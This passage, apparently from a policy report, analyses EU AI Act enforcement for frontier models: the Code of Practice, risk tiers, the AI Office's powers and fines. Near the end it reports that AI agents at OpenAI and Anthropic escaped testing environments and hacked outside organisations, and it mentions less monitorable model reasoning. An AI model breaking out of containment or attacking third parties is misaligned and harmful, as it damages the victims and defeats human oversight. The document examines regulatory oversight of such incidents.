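| Report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | Five days |
| Report a death | Ten days |
| Report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
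| Follow up on an incident | Every four weeks until it is resolved, with a final report within 60 days after that |

The incident deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Under both Article 9 and the Code, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code constrains that decision more, because a signatory must justify its criteria in writing, include a safety margin and give the AI Office the result without being asked.

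Setting tiers in advance only partly stops providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release, although CSET argues that it does stop them. A provider can still change its framework, but must record how and why in a changelog. This lets the AI Office see a convenient change but does not prevent it.

The tiers may also measure the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that many company frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to real-world impact. The Code separately requires an estimate of how likely and how severe each harm is, but a rating such as "moderate" is enough, and the tiers do not have to be based on that estimate. In the example, the 50 per cent limit is not tied to an expected number of attacks or victims.

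Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that providers present value judgements as technical ones. When OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This guards against underestimating the model, but it is still a choice about which error is worse. OpenAI also released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where such choices arise, so that each provider has to explain its own and outsiders can compare them.

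The Code partly does this. A model report must explain how the company scored its evaluations, and the chapter gives less legible reasoning as an example of what to tell the AI Office. But the company does not have to identify these as value judgements, and the public may never see them, because signatories publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

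### Broad principles or specific rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) examines how much discretion to leave to developers. A principle might require AI systems to be safe, while a rule might prescribe a particular test for dangerous capabilities. Compared with principles, rules give companies more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated more easily and encourage box-ticking.

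They recommended that policymakers start with principles, have regulators closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' capacity. Rules could follow as knowledge improved. They assumed that the risks were poorly understood, that many safety practices were new, and that developers were best placed to improve those practices. The last assumption gives more support to letting companies design the tests than to letting them decide how much risk the public should bear, because that is not a technical question.

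Article 55 consists of principles, while the Code falls between principles and precise rules. Its rules on timing and documents are precise, but it qualifies most of the substance with "appropriate" or "state of the art". The chairs suggested reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, which would let the AI Office turn what it learns into firmer rules.

Principles without close oversight would leave companies largely to themselves, and close oversight depends heavily on staffing. The chairs asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. In September 2026 it had about 40, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

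### Whether receiving a framework amounts to approving it

Under the Code, companies write their own rules much as Braithwaite proposed. Each signatory drafts a framework for its own models, and the four mandatory risks, the measurable tiers and the safety margin act as minimum standards. These standards are firmer than anything in Article 9, but they come from a voluntary code, whereas Braithwaite wanted the legislature to set them. A company that does not sign the Code does not have to write a framework in this form.

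Ratification is weaker because, although the AI Office receives every signatory's framework, the chapter contains no step at which the Office approves it or sends it back. A framework counts as "confirmed" once it has the "required approvals under the applicable governance procedures", which in context means the company's own procedures.

The timing also suggests that this is a filing requirement. If a company releases a model within six weeks of notifying the Commission, the AI Office may first see the framework a week before release. The Office will often have longer, because companies must notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will pass the threshold. But the model report, which contains the argument that the risks are acceptable, can arrive on release day or later.

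If the AI Office reads a company's framework and raises no objection, its silence has no stated legal effect, and it can still object after the model is released. One could argue that the silence amounts to approval in practice, and a company would certainly take some comfort from it. Being able to object later is useful to a regulator that has had little time to read the framework, but it also means that no public body has to accept a company's risk tiers before the public is exposed to the model.

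The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. This resembles what Ayres and Braithwaite called coregulation, in which government ratifies an industry's rulebook. If a company does not rely on the Code, the Commission must assess its alternative means of compliance. Meta refused to sign, so its methods are subject to an individual assessment that signatories' frameworks do not formally receive, although Article 55 does not require a company to wait for the outcome before releasing a model.

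Workload does not explain the missing step. The American mine safety agency needed at most 30 person-days for an unusual plan. At that rate, fifteen frameworks would take 450 person-days, or about two years of one official's time. Even if an AI framework took ten times as long, the work would occupy about half of the safety unit for a year. The AI Office would also have earlier work to build on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance.

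### Roles and audit inside the company

The Code contains the organisational roles and internal checks that Schuett missed in Article 9. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

- Oversight belongs to a board committee or another independent body.
- Ownership belongs to the executives who run research or products, since their work creates the risk.
- Support and monitoring belong to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
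- Assurance belongs to someone like a head of internal audit, who reports to the board on whether the process is adequate.

A company that adopts this arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to meet the requirement, but it can divide the work differently. In its report on these roles, the European Commission focuses on how to allocate them, because it found that this most needed clarifying, and provides a checklist.

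The separation between the risk officer and the product executives resembles Braithwaite's independent compliance group. The Code also addresses the worry that managers would underfund such a group, by requiring the company's management bodies to ensure that people with these responsibilities get appropriate staff, funds, information and computing power.

The Code lets smaller companies use simpler arrangements. Braithwaite made a similar allowance, but he expected the state to inspect small firms directly in return. The Code provides only for possible support from the AI Office.

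The Code does not include Braithwaite's requirement that the compliance director tell the authority when management has overruled the compliance group. A model report must describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision, but it does not specifically have to mention any objection by the risk officer. The yearly reassessment must list any departures from the framework and the reasons for them, but the company has to send it to the AI Office only if asked.

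## Enforcement by the AI Office and national authorities

The Commission could not enforce Article 55 during the first year it applied. It gained the power to demand documents, test models and impose fines on 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

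### Dialogue and requests for information

A provider commits no offence by answering vaguely in a dialogue. The signatory in the earlier example, whose model completed 44 per cent of the simulated attacks, chose a safety margin of 10 points. If it had chosen 5, the AI Office would probably have begun by asking why.

If the answer is unconvincing, the Commission can use Article 91 to request the documents the provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In the example, the Commission could ask for the full test results and the calculation behind the margin.

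According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a request for information gets a second one and risks a fine only after that. EU competition law has a similar two-step procedure. Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so the second request looks more like a policy of gradual escalation than a legal right.

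The Scientific Panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if a third of its members agree, though the AI Office may refuse (Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)).

### Evaluating the model

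Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do so if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The second ground does not require suspicion of a breach, so the AI Office could use it for spot checks.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. When the Commission demands access to a model, it must specify the technical means and the deadline. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (its adjustable values), the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a provider could learn which tests the evaluators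 run and prepare its next model for them.

In the example, evaluators could repeat the 200 attacks and try harder to bring out the model's abilities. If the model completed 56 per cent of them, it would belong in tier 3 even with no margin added, so it would no longer matter whether the margin should be 5 or 10 points.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A ban would leave few candidates, because much of the experience in testing advanced models comes from working for the companies that make them. Providers can object to an expert they consider unqualified or not independent.

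### Required measures, commitments and withdrawal

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the article does not require an evaluation for these harsher measures. They need only be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably find it disproportionate to start with a recall.

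A provider can avoid a formal measure by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding by decision. The company in the example might promise a 10-point margin for all future tests. This procedure is the closest the Act comes to what Braithwaite proposed, because the company writes a rule for its own circumstances and a public authority ratifies it. But it happens only after the AI Office has become concerned about a model.

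It is unclear whether breaking a voluntary commitment is punishable in itself. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure that the Commission "requested", and a company could argue that the Commission never requested the commitment. The implementing regulation does let the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a company breaks its commitments.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and a prima facie finding of an infringement. This is the closest the Commission comes to having a veto before release. A court might strike the power down, because it appears in the implementing regulation but not in Articles 92, 93 or 101 of the Act. A provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislators did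 not.

### Fines for model providers

The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, withholding information or supplying misleading information, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*).

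| Worldwide annual turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, and it rises as a share of turnover from 7.5 per cent at €200 million to 75 per cent at €20 million. The actual fine must be proportionate and reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so a small provider would be unlikely to pay the maximum.

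The Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A company that chose a 5-point margin without calculating the sampling error would probably be negligent. One that based its margin on a careful statistical argument that turned out to be wrong might escape a fine. Ignorance of the law is a poor defence. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), which concerned data-protection fines with the same fault requirement, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company is liable if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement. The Court did not require managers to have known of the conduct.

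When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice or Article 93. This requirement does not specify whether commitments raise or lower the fine. They will presumably lower it for a signatory that tried to comply, but a signatory that broke a written commitment would find it harder to argue that it didn't know what to do.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages, not counting evidence. It can see the documents that the findings mention, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally see the rest of the file under a confidentiality agreement. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

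The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. If a breach ended in September 2026 and the Commission sent a request in September 2028, it could impose a fine until September 2033. Further requests could extend the deadline to September 2036, or later if a court case suspended the period.

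### National authorities and Article 9

National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, but the AI Office can supervise a system itself if the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

An authority that doubts the CV company's figures can demand its technical documentation and the data used to train and test the software. The authority can see the source code only if other ways of checking have proved insufficient. If the software breaches the Act, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within no more than 15 working days.

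Under Article 82, the authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This power matters because Article 9 does not define acceptable risk. If the CV company had followed every step but chosen a lax limit, the authority could still require it to reduce the gap between the two groups. But the authority would have to show that the software presents a risk to fundamental rights, and it would usually learn of the risk only after the software had rejected people.

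Article 99 sets the maximum fines, and member states write the detailed rules, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. A provider that breaches Article 9 faces up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits were €20 million or 4 per cent in the draft that Schuett analysed. The maximum for giving an authority misleading information is €7.5 million or 1 per cent.

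For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. If the CV company had a turnover of €20 million, it could pay at most €600,000 for breaching Article 9. A provider of a general-purpose model with the same turnover could in principle pay €15 million, because Article 101 contains no exception for small companies.

No authority has enforced the high-risk duties yet, because the legislators postponed them. National authorities can get technical help from the Scientific Panel (EUR-Lex), which may matter a good deal in smaller member states.

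### The first requests and the reported probes

The AI Office faced its first test before its enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked outside organisations. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

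The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

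Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It did not send the security questions to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. A responsive regulator would do much the same and save its formal powers for companies that have been less forthcoming.

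In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

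On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, then, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company.

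### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Both incidents happened during tests, which any such case would have to address. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this puts the incidents outside the Act.

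Virkkunen says the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 lends this view some support because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. The Act also requires providers to notify the Commission before release, which suggests that legislators wanted supervision to begin before then.

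The lawyers can answer that the article covers risks from development only for models that a company goes on to sell. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but this will probably not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

The exemption covers only activity before a model is placed on the market, so it does not apply if the agents were running on a model already on the market. If the company had never released the model, the text supports the lawyers' position, and the Code cannot change that because a voluntary document cannot widen the scope of the Act. In that case, the AI Office could check the results of the company's tests at release, but could not punish the company for running those tests dangerously.

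### Staff and the ability to check

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including about 40 in its safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). With 15 providers under Article 55, the unit would have fewer than three people for each, even if it did nothing else. The provider's staff who answer the Office's questions will often have built the model.

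The Commission says it has built the structures and skills it needs to use its powers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was adding an enforcement team to the AI Office. According to Mätzler, the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser on model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Scientific Panel adds expertise, but its members also have other jobs, mostly in universities. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October (European Commission) and first met in person on 23 November (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

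It is still unclear how well the AI Office can verify what companies tell it. It noticed that the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic were incomplete, which takes some expertise. But the public learned of both incidents because the companies disclosed them, and the enforcement steps reported so far have all been requests for documents. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office was still asking experts how to carry out "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The Office has a legal right to see almost everything, but it has not yet shown publicly that it can use that access to catch a false or careless claim.

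### Audit and punishment in Braithwaite's terms

Braithwaite's fourth element is a public audit of the firm's self-monitoring. The AI Office's legal powers to enforce Article 55 are at least as strong as he asked for, since his inspectors would have made only some spot checks, while the Office can demand the same access an employee has. But no rule requires the Office to audit each provider regularly. Braithwaite also wanted inspectors to check whether a company's internal compliance group was independent, and none of the reported questions concerns this.

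The audit element is weaker for Article 9, which requires no such group. National authorities can inspect documents and data, but they will mostly react to complaints and incidents.

Both regimes provide the fifth element, punishment, for breaches of the Act, but neither makes it an offence for a company to break its own risk rules. If the signatory in the example released a tier 4 model that its framework told it to hold back, the Commission would have to prove that the release also breached Article 55. The framework would be strong evidence of negligence, but Chrysler could not argue that it had broken only its own rules when it departed from its approved specifications. Article 101 fines apply only to the model provider, so a compliance director who conceals that managers overruled the safety team faces no personal penalty under that article. The whistleblower channel may reveal some of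 these cases, but only if employees come forward.

### How closely the powers match the enforcement pyramid

The AI Office's approach matches the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid well. The Office starts with dialogue, spares cooperative companies some formal requests, and has so far escalated step by step with OpenAI and Anthropic. Fines can be set at any amount up to the maximum, which avoids the problem of a regulator whose only sanction is too drastic to use.

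The upper levels of the enforcement pyramid are less orderly. Ayres and Braithwaite put suspension and loss of a licence above fines, but AI companies have no such licence. Withdrawal from the market is the nearest equivalent, and the Commission can request it before imposing any fine. If the company refuses, the immediate sanction is a fine, so the most severe measure is enforced partly through a milder one. There is also no criminal prosecution at EU level.

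The threat of withdrawal may not be credible, because businesses across Europe build products on these models, and taking a popular one off the market would hurt them as well as the provider. The Commission could much more easily restrict a model that has not been released yet, but it may have to rely on its untested interim measures to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's choices in its first months will shape whether providers take the Code seriously. If the Commission drops the two cases because of the research exemption, companies will learn that the exemption protects them during testing, but this would not show that the Office is unwilling to act after release.
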